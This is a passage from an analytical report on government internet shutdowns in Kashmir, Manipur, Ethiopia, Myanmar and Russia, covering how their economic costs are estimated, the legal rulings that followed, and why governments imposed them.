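| January 18, 2020 | Whitelisted sites on 2G in the rest of Jammu and two Kashmir districts; fixed lines for software firms |
| January 24, 2020 | Whitelisted sites on 2G in every district |
| March 4, 2020 | All sites, with mobile data still limited to 2G |
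| February 5, 2021 | Full mobile speed everywhere |

The whitelist grew from 329 sites at the end of January to 1,674 on February 24, but it never included social media. The government's top lawyers had told the court in November 2019 that it had never restricted the internet in Jammu. That claim is hard to reconcile with the January orders, which restored mobile data there one group of districts at a time.

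From March 2020 people in Kashmir were allowed to open any site, but most did not fully work at 2G speeds, according to *Kashmir's Internet Siege* (2020), a report by a coalition of rights groups. The pandemic then moved schools and much medical advice online. Journalists and private schools went to court for 4G, or at least a trial of it in some districts. The government replied that people could download health advice over 2G, that fixed lines had no speed limit, and that children could follow lessons on television and radio.

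On May 11, 2020, the court accepted that the request would deserve consideration in normal times, but it gave more weight to militant attacks. It also noted that the orders did not explain why every district needed the same limit. It set up a committee of three senior officials, headed by the national home secretary, to decide whether the restrictions were still necessary, in effect asking the government to review its own policy. Officials allowed 4G in two districts that August and in the rest of the territory six months later.

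### What the Kashmir shutdown cost

The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the valley's main trade body, published the best-known estimate in December 2019, a loss of 178.8 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion) over the first 120 days. According to Hassan's *Kashmir lost Rs 17800 cr in 120 days*, the chamber started from the region's 2017–18 GDP and assigned the valley 55% of it, based on its share of the population. The chamber also made a separate estimate by counting businesses and workers in each sector, which gave a lower loss of 143 billion rupees, along with 496,000 lost jobs, according to Kashmir Reader's *Kashmir economy crippled*.

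The GDP method seems to count most of the valley's output as lost. The chamber's total would equal the valley's entire output for 120 days if the whole region's annual GDP had been 989 billion rupees, and the actual figure was probably somewhat higher.

Both estimates also cover the whole crackdown, and nobody has separated out the share of the losses caused by the loss of internet access. Curfews and troops kept people at home, and many traders closed their shops in protest or for fear of reprisals, as Prothom Alo's *Kashmir shutdown caused losses of more than $1 bln* reports.

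Earlier research by the think tank ICRIER suggests that this share could be small. It estimated that internet shutdowns had cost Kashmir about 40 billion rupees over six years, according to Citizen Matters' *18000 crore rupees, nearly 5 lakh jobs lost as Kashmir reels*. Those shutdowns lasted a total of 7,776 hours, so the loss was roughly 120 million rupees per day of shutdown. The chamber's estimate is about 1.5 billion a day, 12 times as much. But ICRIER was mostly measuring cuts to mobile data, when people could still make calls and some offices could use fixed lines, whereas in August 2019 calls and fixed lines were cut off too.

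The chamber's later totals are even harder to interpret. Its $2.9 billion estimate of losses from January to June 2020 includes months of India's pandemic lockdown, which began in March.

The government did not accept the chamber's figures or publish any of its own. In November 2019 an opposition member asked the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, about the chamber's early estimate of more than 100 billion rupees. Goyal doubted that the chamber had used a proper method and said the number could not be verified, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Financial implications for business in Jammu, Kashmir and Ladakh* (2019), a record of the upper house. He also said the regional authorities had sent no specific report of business losses. His doubt about the method was reasonable, but the government could have commissioned an outside assessment itself. The chamber had planned to ask a court to appoint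 an outside assessor, DW reports.

### The Anuradha Bhasin ruling and what states did about it

Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10, 2019. The newspaper could not publish its Srinagar edition from August 6 to October 11. The government's lawyers first claimed that the shutdown orders were privileged, then produced only samples, saying there were too many orders and that officials changed them daily. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold them. It ruled on January 10, 2020, five months into the shutdown.

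The court held that India's constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet, though it did not rule on whether there is a right to internet access itself, because nobody had argued for one. It also set conditions for future shutdowns:

- Officials must publish every order, so that people affected can challenge it in court.
- They cannot suspend internet access indefinitely.
- The restriction must be proportionate and last no longer than necessary.
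- The review committee must look at each order again within seven working days of its last review.
- Where a shutdown continues, officials must consider allowing government sites, hospital services and limited online banking.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Kashmir shutdown was lawful, and it did not order the government to reconnect anyone. The headline of Global Voices' *Supreme Court of India declares internet ban in Jammu and Kashmir unconstitutional* (2020) therefore overstates the ruling. The article quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, which considered the judgment a sound basis for challenging future shutdowns but had reservations about it.

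The ruling probably brought some access back sooner, since the first order restoring mobile data came four days later. But the government could comply by allowing access to a few hundred approved websites. On January 16 the Kashmir valley still had no mobile data, and broadband there was limited to major institutions, according to CPJ's *Lawyer Mishi Choudhury on what India shutdowns ruling* (2020).

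In November 2020 the national government amended the 2017 rules so that no shutdown order could last more than 15 days. Officials can issue a new order when the old one expires, so a shutdown can still continue beyond 15 days.

States have complied poorly with the duty to publish shutdown orders. The authorities in Jammu and Kashmir told the parliamentary committee that they had put 93 orders online since the ruling. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that elsewhere, most of the state governments responsible for the 428 shutdowns recorded between 2020 and 2024 did not publish their orders.

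The committee found that the national government could not say how many shutdowns there had been, because neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept records of the orders that states issued. They also did not know which states had set up review committees, or whether any reviewer had overturned an order. Delhi had not yet set up a review committee. The committee had to rely on a media count of 518 shutdowns between January 2012 and March 2021, which it could not verify. It also criticised state governments for cutting access to stop exam cheating or deal with local crime, neither of which it considered a public emergency.

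The committee asked for a central public database and pointed out that the home ministry already collects statistics on riots. The government refused. It argued that a database was unnecessary because the Supreme Court now required officials to publish every order, but officials do not always do so.

### Manipur in 2023

After all these rules were in place, Manipur, a small state on the border with Myanmar, had a shutdown about as long as Kashmir's. On May 3, 2023, fighting broke out between the Meitei majority and the Kuki-Zo minority. The state government cut mobile data that day and broadband the next, then renewed the orders every few days. It allowed some broadband again in late July, on condition that customers did not use social media or VPNs. It restored mobile data on September 23 but cut it again three days later, when pictures of two murdered students set off protests. Most of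 the state did not get mobile data back until December. By then the violence had killed about 200 people and driven some 60,000 from their homes.

Both critics and supporters of shutdowns can cite one crime in Manipur. On May 4 a mob stripped two Kuki women and paraded them through a village. The attackers were reportedly angry about a false rumour that Kukis had raped and killed a Meitei woman, which had spread with a photograph from an unrelated murder near Delhi. Officials say they want shutdowns to stop rumours like this. A video of the attack did not reach the wider public until July 19, eleven weeks later. Police made their first arrest the next day, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke publicly about the violence in Manipur for the first time. The shutdown probably helped to hide the crime. Officials could answer that the same video might have led to revenge killings if it had spread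 in May.

### The government's case

Indian officials have good reason to fear online rumours. In 2018 mobs killed more than 20 people after false warnings about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Such a message can reach thousands of people before police can deny it, and a shutdown stops it immediately. Shops can recover some of their lost sales later, but deaths in a riot are permanent. Officials also have to decide before they know how bad the violence will be, and if a shutdown prevents a riot, they have little evidence afterwards that it was needed.

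In the Bhasin case the government's lawyers argued that narrower measures would not have worked in Kashmir, because the authorities could not separate troublemakers from ordinary users and people outside the country could send targeted messages to incite violence. They said an attempt to block only certain sites there in 2017 had failed. They also pointed to 2016, when security forces killed a militant leader and months of deadly unrest followed. Jammu and Kashmir's own government put the economic loss from that unrest at 160 billion rupees, according to *Economics of Kashmir Conflict*. If a blackout in 2019 prevented similar unrest, the losses avoided might have covered its cost.

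Far fewer people died in protests in 2019 than in 2016. But the government had also sent in troops, imposed curfews and detained thousands of people, so it is impossible to say how much the blackout contributed to the drop.

In the 4G case, the government reported 108 militant incidents between August 5, 2019, and April 25, 2020, in which 30 civilians and more than 20 members of the security forces died. These numbers show that the threat was real and that militants could still carry out attacks when the region had no internet access or only 2G. The petitioners argued that such attacks had become less common since the internet came to Kashmir, though such a decline could have many causes.

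Some states have been more careful. Bihar told the committee that it had cut access three times in two years, each time in a single district for four or five days. Its procedures allow a shutdown only when there is no other way to stop harmful messages, and they exempt government networks used for banking and the railways. A shutdown like this is much easier to justify than 18 months of restrictions in Kashmir, because rumours do the most damage in the first hours and days of a riot.

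The government has little evidence for any of this. A home ministry official told the committee that shutdowns were "well worth the trouble that is caused to some members of the society", but conceded that this judgment was subjective and based on experience. Neither the home ministry nor the telecoms department had studied whether shutdowns reduce violence. BloombergQuint's *Internet Shutdowns Over 6 Years Cost India 1.2 Times Budget* reports that ICRIER's researchers heard anecdotes from administrators but found no robust evidence. Jan Rydzak's study of Indian protests suggests that shutdowns can make them more violent.

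### Where the losses fell

ICRIER's loss estimate of $3.04 billion for 2012 to 2017 covered 16,315 hours of shutdowns, half of them in 2017. Top10VPN's estimate for 2020 alone was almost as high, at $2.8 billion, and much of it came from Kashmir. The 2020 figure included 7,272 hours of throttling, exactly the number of hours from March 4, when Kashmir was given access to all websites at 2G speed, to December 31. *India lost over Rs 20,000 crore due to internet shutdowns*, published by Scroll.in, reports that ICRIER defined a shutdown as a complete disruption of mobile or fixed-line internet, so its estimate would not have counted those hours.

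By 2024 Top10VPN's estimate of the cost had fallen 88%, to $322.9 million, mainly because Kashmir's long restrictions had ended. The number of shutdowns fell much less, from 109 in 2020 to 84 in 2024 and 65 in 2025, according to Access Now.

The telecoms industry's estimates also need caution. Mobile operators say they lose 24.5 million rupees for every hour of shutdown in one of the country's 22 licence areas. At that rate, a year-long national shutdown would cost them 4.7 trillion rupees, more than the whole industry earns. The committee repeated the hourly figure, along with the $2.8 billion for 2020, which it took from newspapers.

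The losses were heavily concentrated in small regional economies. Jammu and Kashmir had about 63% of India's shutdowns, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Kashmir's Internet Siege*, but it produces less than 1% of the country's GDP. Manipur produces less than 0.2%. Even if the Kashmir chamber's $2.5 billion figure is correct and the internet shutdown caused all of the loss, it was about 0.09% of India's annual GDP, though it was most of what the valley would have produced in those four months. India's government therefore showed that it would let one small region suffer an enormous loss, but not that it would accept a large loss for the whole country.

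The national government also had little to fear from voters in Jammu and Kashmir, which elected only 6 of the 543 members of the lower house in 2019. Modi's party, the BJP, won none of the Kashmir Valley's three seats. Ending the region's autonomy was a long-standing BJP promise and was popular with its supporters elsewhere. In Manipur, the BJP and its ally lost both of the state's seats in 2024, the year after the shutdown there, but Modi remained prime minister.

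Gujarat does not fully fit this explanation. It is Modi's home state and one of India's richest, yet it had the largest loss of any state in ICRIER's study. A single mobile shutdown there in 2015 cost an estimated $1.12 billion. By ICRIER's estimates, an hour of shutdown cost about 20 times as much in Gujarat as in Jammu and Kashmir, but Gujarat was offline for much less time, 724 hours in six years compared with 7,776.

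Kashmir and Manipur also had far more violence than most of India, so the threat itself could explain why their shutdowns lasted so long. Delhi is a rough comparison. Riots there killed 53 people in February 2020, and the home ministry later cited them as an example of when a shutdown is worthwhile. Yet neither the ministry nor Delhi's own government cut off the capital during the riots. According to evidence given to the committee, the ministry had ordered only two shutdowns, both in December 2019, and Delhi's government had ordered none.

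## Ethiopia and Myanmar: shutdowns during civil war

India's shutdowns spared most of the national economy. The rulers of Ethiopia and Myanmar cut off their whole countries during political crises, and later kept regions at war offline for months or years. These cases come closer to a government harming its own economy, but they are harder to interpret. A government fighting a civil war may want the other side's region to be poorer, so it may have intended the losses there rather than reluctantly accepted them.

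### Ethiopia's national shutdowns of 2019 and 2020

On June 22, 2019, gunmen killed the president of Ethiopia's Amhara region and senior army officers in the capital, Addis Ababa. The government called this a failed coup against Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed and cut off the internet nationwide. The Internet Society estimates that the blackout lasted about four days and eight hours. Global Voices reports that it ended after ten days, with intermittent access in between, which may explain the difference.

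Abiy defended the shutdown at a news conference on August 1. He said economic losses were better than the loss of a single life (BBC News, 2019). He added that if saving lives and property required it, "the internet would be closed permanently, let alone for a week" (Africanews, 2019).

Few heads of government have stated the trade-off so openly. Taken literally, the principle would justify any economic loss to prevent one death, and would have kept Ethiopia offline almost all the time. The government also cut internet and text services that same June to stop cheating in school exams, which doesn't fit the principle. Ethiopia had been shutting down the internet during unrest since 2016, and the activist Atnafu Brhane told CNN (2019) that Abiy's administration had returned to the practice within months.

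Abiy was willing to accept economic losses from repeated shutdowns, but the available estimates of those losses were very low. CIPESA estimated that a day without internet across all of Ethiopia would cost $3.5 million, a little over 1% of the country's daily output.

The next national shutdown lasted much longer. On June 29, 2020, gunmen in Addis Ababa shot dead Hachalu Hundessa, an ethnic Oromo singer whose songs had accompanied the protests that brought Abiy to power. The government cut off the internet the next morning and did not fully restore mobile data until July 23. It feared that calls for revenge would turn protests over his death into ethnic killings, and it had reason to, since police later counted 239 dead. But most of those deaths seem to have come in the first few days, when the country was already offline, so the shutdown did not prevent the worst of the violence, though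 it may have kept the toll from rising further.

The government tried to limit the economic damage by keeping banks and a few other institutions online. Maya Misikir, a journalist interviewed by CPJ, got online through contacts at a bank. Even without allowing for the exemption for these institutions, the loss over 23 days at CIPESA's rate is about $80 million, less than 0.1% of Ethiopia's annual GDP.

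The Ethiopian government could shut down the internet easily because the only commercial provider, Ethio Telecom, was a state company. OpenGlobalRights' *Weaponizing internet shutdowns to evade accountability for rights violations* adds that Ethiopia has no direct access to the stations where undersea cables come ashore, which also made the internet easier to restrict. Outsiders don't know who gives the shutdown orders, which a private operator would probably have wanted in writing. Global Voices doubts that they came from the telecoms regulator, which had neither the mandate nor the technical means, and names the Information Network Security Agency, a government cybersecurity body, as the other candidate.

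### The Tigray blackout

The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) dominated Ethiopia's government from 1991 until Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018, then retreated to Tigray, its home region in the north. On the night of November 3, 2020, its forces attacked federal army bases there. Abiy sent in troops, and within hours about six million people had lost phone and internet service.

The government blamed the TPLF. Ethio Telecom published security-camera footage that it said showed saboteurs at its site in Mekelle, the regional capital. Sabotage might explain the first night, but not the following months. CPJ reports that by March 2021, when federal forces held Mekelle, calls and texts worked in and around the city while the internet stayed off. A network that can carry calls can usually carry some data too, so the continued internet shutdown looks deliberate.

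After Tigrayan forces recaptured Mekelle in June 2021, telecoms, banking and electricity stopped again across most of the region. With few exceptions, phone service did not return until after the war. A UN investigation documented the suspension of these services and its severe humanitarian consequences, according to WardheerNews' *Tigray Cut Off Again as Communications Blackout Deepens Civilian Misery* (2026).

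By November 2022 the official explanation had changed. Addis Ababa was hosting the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum while Tigray was still offline, and Abiy told delegates that the internet had helped spread disinformation during an armed rebellion. The technology minister said there was no timeline for reconnecting the region.

The two sides had signed a peace agreement in Pretoria on November 2 that required the government to restore essential services. Phone service returned to some towns within weeks, and Mekelle got internet access early in 2023. Many rural areas waited far longer, partly because the fighting had wrecked towers, cables and power lines. Scoop's *AU Must Take Urgent Steps To Help Reconnect Tigray To The Internet* carries a petition asking the African Union, based in Addis Ababa, to press the government for full access.

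### Why the measured loss was so small

Fewer than one in five Ethiopians used the internet at the time, and Tigray had about 6% of the population. Scaling CIPESA's national estimate to that share gives a loss of $210,000 a day, or about $150 million over the two years of the war. Top10VPN estimated a higher loss, about $165 million for Ethiopia in 2021 alone, but this was still only around 0.15% of GDP.

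*Ethiopian official promises change in Tigray after troops retake regional capital* (Kazziha and Kiyaro, 2026) reports that researchers at Ghent University in Belgium estimate about 500,000 civilians died in the war, including people who starved or could not get medical care. AFP's *Heavy fighting, telecoms disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026) gives an estimated toll of more than 600,000. The cost formulas leave out these deaths because they count only output that depends on the internet, and Tigray had little such output.

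People who never go online still depend on networks. A bank branch needs a connection to check a balance, so even a farmer without a smartphone could lose access to his or her savings. Aid agencies could not easily find out where people were hungry, and with the banks shut they had to bring in cash to pay their staff. Health workers could not phone for supplies or an ambulance.

It is much harder to say how many deaths the blackout itself caused, because the same siege also stopped electricity, banking and nearly all aid. Even if a nurse could have phoned for insulin, soldiers would still have had to let the truck through. Al Jazeera's *Fighting in northern Ethiopia spurs fears of blackout and blockade* (2026) attributes famine-like conditions for hundreds of thousands of people to the blackout and the blockade together, and the evidence does not support a much more specific claim.

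Ethiopia's later figures show that the estimates have little to do with how severe a shutdown is. For 2023, Top10VPN put the country's loss at $1.59 billion, nearly ten times its figure for 2021, when Tigray had no internet at all. The government had blocked several social media platforms nationwide from February to July 2023, during a split in the Ethiopian Orthodox Church, and had then cut mobile internet in Amhara. The Amhara shutdown alone cannot explain the increase. The region has about a fifth of the population, and five months there amount to only slightly more person-days of lost access than a year in Tigray. Most of the increase must come from the social media block or from changes in the tool's inputs.

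### What the Tigray blackout did for the government

The blackout hid atrocities for months. In late November 2020, Eritrean troops fighting on the government's side killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum. Detailed accounts reached the outside world only in early 2021, and Abiy did not admit that Eritrean soldiers were in Tigray until March. Outside pressure on the government might have come sooner if survivors could have sent pictures.

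The blackout had no clear military benefit. Tigrayan forces retook their capital while the region was largely offline, then advanced to within a few hundred kilometres of Addis Ababa by November 2021. Armed drones did far more than the blackout to turn them back. Unlike civilians, an army with radios and satellite phones can do without the public network.

The blackout was probably more useful as part of the siege. Tigray's leaders repeatedly demanded the return of telecoms, banking and electricity before or during peace talks, which gave the government something to trade. If Tigray's poverty gave the government bargaining power, the government had no reason to count it as a loss, and the case shows less about willingness to accept losses.

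### Amhara from 2023, and Tigray again in 2026

In April 2023 the government moved to dissolve regional security forces. In Amhara, whose fighters had helped the government against the TPLF, the plan led to protests and then an insurgency by militias known as Fano. The authorities cut mobile internet in parts of the region in April and again, more widely, when heavy fighting broke out in August. The government declared a state of emergency and presented the insurgents as a threat to public order. Parts of Amhara did not get mobile data back until around mid-2024, and the insurgency continued.

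Amhara also shows that ending a monopoly does not end shutdowns. The government could still cut off the region after Safaricom, a Kenyan-led private operator, opened for business in Ethiopia in October 2022. Atnafu, quoted in Mogtimes' *When Violence Flares, Ethiopia Continues to Turn Off Internet*, said Oromia had been a frequent target too. Cutting off one region at a time keeps most of the country's economy online and places most of the burden on people who already distrust the government.

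War returned to Tigray in September 2026. The TPLF, now allied with other armed groups that wanted to remove Abiy, seized the region's airports on September 23. Two days later, NetBlocks confirmed an internet disruption that matched accounts of a telecoms blackout, according to Reuters' *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026).

This time the TPLF may have ordered the shutdown. Al Jazeera cites a Reuters report that the party told Ethio Telecom and Safaricom to cut off access, and a source who said the purpose may have been to reduce the government's advantage in drones. According to WardheerNews, someone close to the TPLF denied that the party was responsible and blamed the federal government. It is still unclear who gave the order. The drone explanation is partly plausible, because without phone service informants cannot report where fighters are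 and the army cannot trace the fighters' handsets. But large military drones generally have their own radio or satellite links, so they could still fly without the mobile network.

If the TPLF did give the order, its leaders cut off people in Tigray knowing what the earlier blackout had done. Residents remembered it too, and AFP reports that they stocked up on food, prices rose, and many hurried to buy SIM cards for another network. Ethio Telecom's service failed completely, but the blackout was only partial because a second operator, Safaricom, still had service in places. The shutdown came at a bad time because months of cash shortages had made people more reliant on digital payments.

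A surgeon in Mekelle described treating the wounded for seven or eight days without a mobile network or electricity, according to Addis Standard's *Renewed Fighting in Tigray Pushes Its Fragile Healthcare System Closer to Collapse* (2026). Many doctors had also gone unpaid for months because the federal government had suspended the region's funding, so the blackout hit hospitals that were already failing.

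The TPLF withdrew from Mekelle on October 3, and commercial flights resumed eight days later. On October 24, Prensa Latina's *Retorno de la normalidad en Tigray, tema semanal en Etiopía* (2026) quoted an official of the new, federally appointed administration on the return to normal life. The official mentioned commerce, schools and government offices, but not phones or the internet.

### Myanmar before the coup

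Myanmar's first long shutdown began in June 2019 under the elected government led by Aung San Suu Kyi, which ordered all four mobile operators to stop mobile internet in eight townships of Rakhine State and one in neighbouring Chin State. The army was fighting there against the Arakan Army, an armed group that wants self-rule for the Rakhine people. The government used a telecoms law that allows suspensions in an emergency. According to Telenor, a Norwegian operator that made the order public, the government cited disturbances of the peace and people's use of the internet to coordinate illegal activities.

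About a million people lived in the affected area, one of the poorest parts of the country. Some of the townships got mobile internet back in September 2019 but lost it again in February 2020. The authorities allowed 2G in August 2020. By then the pandemic had arrived, and aid workers had met villagers who had not heard of it.

The army had benefited from the 19-month shutdown, but it restored full service on February 3, 2021, two days after overthrowing Suu Kyi. Fighting in Rakhine had paused in November 2020, and the new rulers presumably wanted to preserve the pause while they dealt with resistance elsewhere.

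The shutdown gave Myanmar's military no lasting advantage over the Arakan Army, which emerged stronger, resumed fighting in late 2023 and held 14 of Rakhine's 17 townships by the end of 2024.

### The coup of February 2021

The army took power on February 1, 2021, alleging fraud in an election that Suu Kyi's party had won heavily. It then faced protests in most towns and a strike by civil servants, bank staff, doctors and railway workers. For the generals this was a threat to their rule and possibly to their freedom. They restricted the internet in steps:

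| Date in 2021 | Measure |
|---|---|
| February 1 | Phone and internet disruptions for several hours during the coup |
| February 4–5 | Blocks on Facebook, then on Twitter and Instagram |
| February 6–7 | National blackout lasting a little over a day |
| February 15 to April 27 | Internet off every night from 1 a.m., at first until 9 a.m. |
| March 15 | Mobile data off nationwide |
| April 2 | Wireless home broadband off as well |
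| From May | Mobile access to a whitelist that included banking services |

According to Telenor, the ministry cited the spread of fake news, national stability and the public interest as reasons for the February 6 blackout. The army never properly explained the night-time cuts. Many people in Myanmar thought the cuts were meant to cover arrests soldiers were making at night, while others suspected that engineers were installing filtering or surveillance equipment.

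The night-time cuts spared most of the working day, which suggests that in February the generals were still trying to keep the economy running. The cut to mobile data a month later took away the only connection most people had. It came the day after security forces killed dozens of people in Hlaingthaya, an industrial suburb of Yangon, on one of the deadliest days of the crackdown. Offices with a fixed line could still work, but the cut disconnected shopkeepers who took orders on Facebook, delivery riders and people who received mobile money from relatives.

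Myanmar's generals also lost money. A military company partly owns Mytel, one of the country's four mobile operators, and the state owns another. Ethiopia's government also gave up revenue from Ethio Telecom, but in Myanmar the losses reached the whole country and lasted for months. Of the cases so far, Myanmar is the clearest example of a ruling group damaging an economy it lived off, at a time when its hold on power was in doubt.

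### Telenor leaves

Telenor had paid $500 million for its licence in 2014 and had about 18 million customers in Myanmar. At first it published the shutdown orders it received, but within two weeks of the coup it said it could no longer do so. In May 2021 it wrote off the entire business, a loss of about $780 million, and in July it agreed to sell to M1, a Lebanese investment group, for $105 million. It later said the authorities had been pressing it to switch on equipment for intercepting customers' communications, which it said would violate European sanctions and its own values.

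The army approved the sale in March 2022, after M1 took on a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, whose owners had links to the military. The partner ended up owning 80% of the company. Ooredoo, the Qatari owner of the only other foreign-controlled network, later sold its business too.

Myanmar suffered an indirect loss that the cost formulas leave out, since a large foreign investor had left with a fraction of what it had put in. The shutdowns were part of the reason it left, but surveillance and the danger to staff seem to have mattered more. The army benefited because it no longer had to deal with an operator that might publish its orders or answer to a parliament in Oslo. Myanmar also moved closer to where Ethiopia had started, with a government that can expect every operator to obey.

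### How much of Myanmar's economic collapse came from the shutdowns

Top10VPN estimated that shutdowns cost Myanmar $2.8 billion in 2021. The World Bank estimated that GDP shrank by 18% in the fiscal year to September 2021. GDP was roughly $79 billion before the coup, so the fall was about $14 billion. By these estimates, the shutdowns may have caused a fifth of that loss.

That calculation is not very informative. The periods differ, because the World Bank's fiscal year includes four months before the coup. The $2.8 billion also comes from a formula, so it would have been the same whether GDP had fallen by 18% or not at all. It looks high for a direct loss, too. With West's average digital share of 4.9% for developing countries and no multiplier, eleven months with everyone in Myanmar offline would cost about $3.5 billion, but the only complete national blackout lasted about a day, fixed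 lines mostly kept working in the daytime, and mobile data was off nationwide for only part of the year. Top10VPN's total must therefore assume a larger digital share, include a multiplier or overlapping outages, or combine some of these.

The real share could still be larger than a fifth, because the shutdowns made other problems worse. Striking staff had closed most bank branches, and the central bank was short of banknotes. Mobile payments were the obvious substitute, but from March most people had no mobile data. If a factory then couldn't pay its workers, the strike, the cash shortage and the shutdown were all necessary causes, so there is no correct way to divide the loss between them. Investors were also leaving, the currency was falling, and a severe wave of Covid hit mid-year.

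Myanmar's mobile data cut was national, so researchers can't compare the areas that lost mobile data with a part of the country that had the coup and the strikes but kept it.

The estimated cost of Myanmar's shutdowns in 2025 can't be compared directly with the forecast fall in its GDP. Top10VPN put the cost at $1.89 billion, about 2.5% of GDP, and in June 2025 the World Bank forecast that GDP would fall by 2.5% in the fiscal year to March 2026. But a fall in GDP is a change from the year before, when shutdowns had already cost $1.58 billion by Top10VPN's estimate. Only the increase, about $310 million or 0.4% of GDP, could have contributed to a new decline. The World Bank mainly blamed the March 2025 earthquake, which it estimated did $11 billion of damage.

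This problem is much smaller for 2021, because most of the restrictions were new that year. Top10VPN estimated the 2020 loss at under $200 million.

### What the army gained from local blackouts

After 2021 Myanmar's army stopped blocking mobile data nationwide and concentrated its shutdowns on areas where it was fighting. From late 2021 it cut internet, mobile and landline connections in Sagaing, a centre of armed resistance in the northwest, leaving a few hours of access every few days, according to *Internet Shutdowns Hide Atrocities*, an Access Now statement reposted by Scoop.

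Access Now counted at least seven shutdowns in Myanmar in 2022 and 95 in 2025. These counts don't reliably measure how much more common shutdowns became, because much of the country was already mostly offline in 2022, and a blackout that covers many townships for a year can count as one. Better local documentation probably explains part of the rise. Myanmar had the highest count in the world in both 2024 and 2025, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*.

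Access Now says that the army uses the blackouts to crush resistance and hide atrocities. They have concealed less than the blackout in Tigray did. On October 23, 2022, military aircraft bombed a gathering of the Kachin Independence Organisation, an ethnic armed movement, in Hpakant Township and killed more than 80 people. According to Access Now's *Internet Shutdowns Shroud And Facilitate Brutality Of Myanmar Junta’s Airstrike*, the blackout delayed local reports by hours and made it harder to establish the death toll. The Axum killings had stayed largely hidden for months. Resistance groups in Myanmar smuggled in Starlink satellite internet terminals, and many lived near a border where they could pick up foreign mobile networks.

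Blackouts can even help the other side. Access Now notes that a sudden cut may mean an attack is coming, so people who lose their signal have a reason to leave. But the warning isn't reliable when connections fail so often.

The shutdowns probably help Myanmar's army locally, because villages cannot warn one another of an advancing column and scattered militias find it harder to coordinate. But the army still lost large parts of the north and west in 2023 and 2024. When it recovered some of that ground in 2025, observers mostly credited conscription, drones and China's pressure on armed groups along the Chinese border. Nobody has shown that areas the army blacked out were easier to hold than similar areas it left connected.

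The harm to civilians is clearer. By the end of 2022 more than 1.4 million people in Myanmar were displaced, and Global Voices reports that the blackouts made it harder for aid workers to reach them or find out what they needed. The 2025 earthquake struck near the city of Sagaing, in a region where the army had been cutting communications for more than three years.

### Shutdowns with no end date

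Shutdowns with no set end date are becoming more common each year, according to *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), which Access Now published that October. Rosson and Anthonio believe the aim is to keep whole populations permanently disconnected. Access Now also launched a public dashboard of ongoing shutdowns.

CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* summarises an account based on anonymous testimony gathered between 2024 and 2026 in Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and Annobón, among other places. Open-ended shutdowns also happen outside war. Equatorial Guinea's government cut off internet access on Annobón, a small island belonging to the country, in July 2024, after residents complained about blasting by a construction company.

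Access Now distinguishes between Myanmar, where repeated and prolonged shutdowns accompany the army's control of the networks, and Tigray, where access returned after the first war and then failed again. It also warns that after a shutdown is declared over, towers may still be in ruins, service may reach only the main towns, or the connection may be intermittent. This makes it hard to say how long any of these shutdowns lasted. The Tigray blackout ended in early 2023 if one working connection in Mekelle counts as restored access, but much later if people two hours outside the city must also have phone service.

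Economics helps to explain why such shutdowns last. After a year offline, most of the businesses that needed the internet have shut, moved or found another way to work, so the government loses little more by waiting another month. Ending the shutdown means paying for repairs and letting witnesses speak. The authorities in Tigray and Sagaing could keep a shutdown going by doing nothing, whereas India's rules require an official to sign a new order every 15 days.

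## Russia, Afghanistan and exam shutdowns: how governments narrow or end them

Tigray and Sagaing could stay offline for years because the authorities lost little by keeping them offline. Shutdowns in Russia and Afghanistan affected the capitals, the banks and the governments' own services. In such cases, a government can restore access, or it can keep the shutdown and exempt the services it needs most. Russia has mostly added exemptions, whereas the Taliban reconnected the whole country after two days. Governments that cut the internet to stop exam cheating face the same choice, although cheating is a much smaller threat.

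### Russia's platform blocks in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram within three weeks. *Russia's social media shutdown is expensive* (Daniel, 2022) reports that by March 17 Top10VPN put the cost of that year's restrictions at $861 million. That was twice its figure for Kazakhstan, whose government had cut off the internet altogether during protests in January. By the end of the year the estimate for Russia had reached $21.59 billion.

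This total is hard to believe. It equals about 1% of Russia's GDP, and GDP fell by only 1–2% in 2022, when the country also faced sweeping sanctions and hundreds of foreign companies left. Losing every free online service for a full year would cost about $5 billion under West's formula, and Russians still had YouTube, WhatsApp, Telegram and the Russian social network VK. Many also kept using Instagram through a VPN. Most users and advertisers had alternatives when the government blocked foreign platforms, so it sacrificed much less than the estimate suggests.

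### Mobile shutdowns from May 2025

Cutting mobile data did more damage, because people lost maps, taxi apps, card payments and banking all at once. Russia had earlier shut down the internet in the North Caucasus, which ISDP (2026), a Stockholm think tank, describes as a testing ground. From May 2025 the authorities cut mobile data all over the country. *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) puts the number of cuts at about 2,000 a month by December, whereas Top10VPN, which merges similar outages, counted 57 for the whole year.

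Top10VPN estimated Russia's loss for 2025 at $11.9 billion, about 0.5% of GDP. Excluding its rough figure of $3.73 billion for the 16-kilobyte limit on Western-hosted sites, the estimate is about $8.2 billion. Top10VPN counted about 146 million people as affected, according to Kohanets in *Russia Cuts the Internet More Than Any Country on Earth in 2025*, which is roughly everyone in Russia, including people without smartphones.

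Russian officials say they cut mobile data to hinder Ukrainian drones, which use cell towers for navigation. This is plausible, since in June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones that reportedly communicated over Russian mobile networks. Russia has also introduced narrower measures that make most sense as defences against drones. A foreign SIM card gets no mobile data for 24 hours after it first connects to a Russian network, and the government later extended the rule to Russian cards that have been used abroad. It also plans a database of approved devices, so that unknown ones cannot connect.

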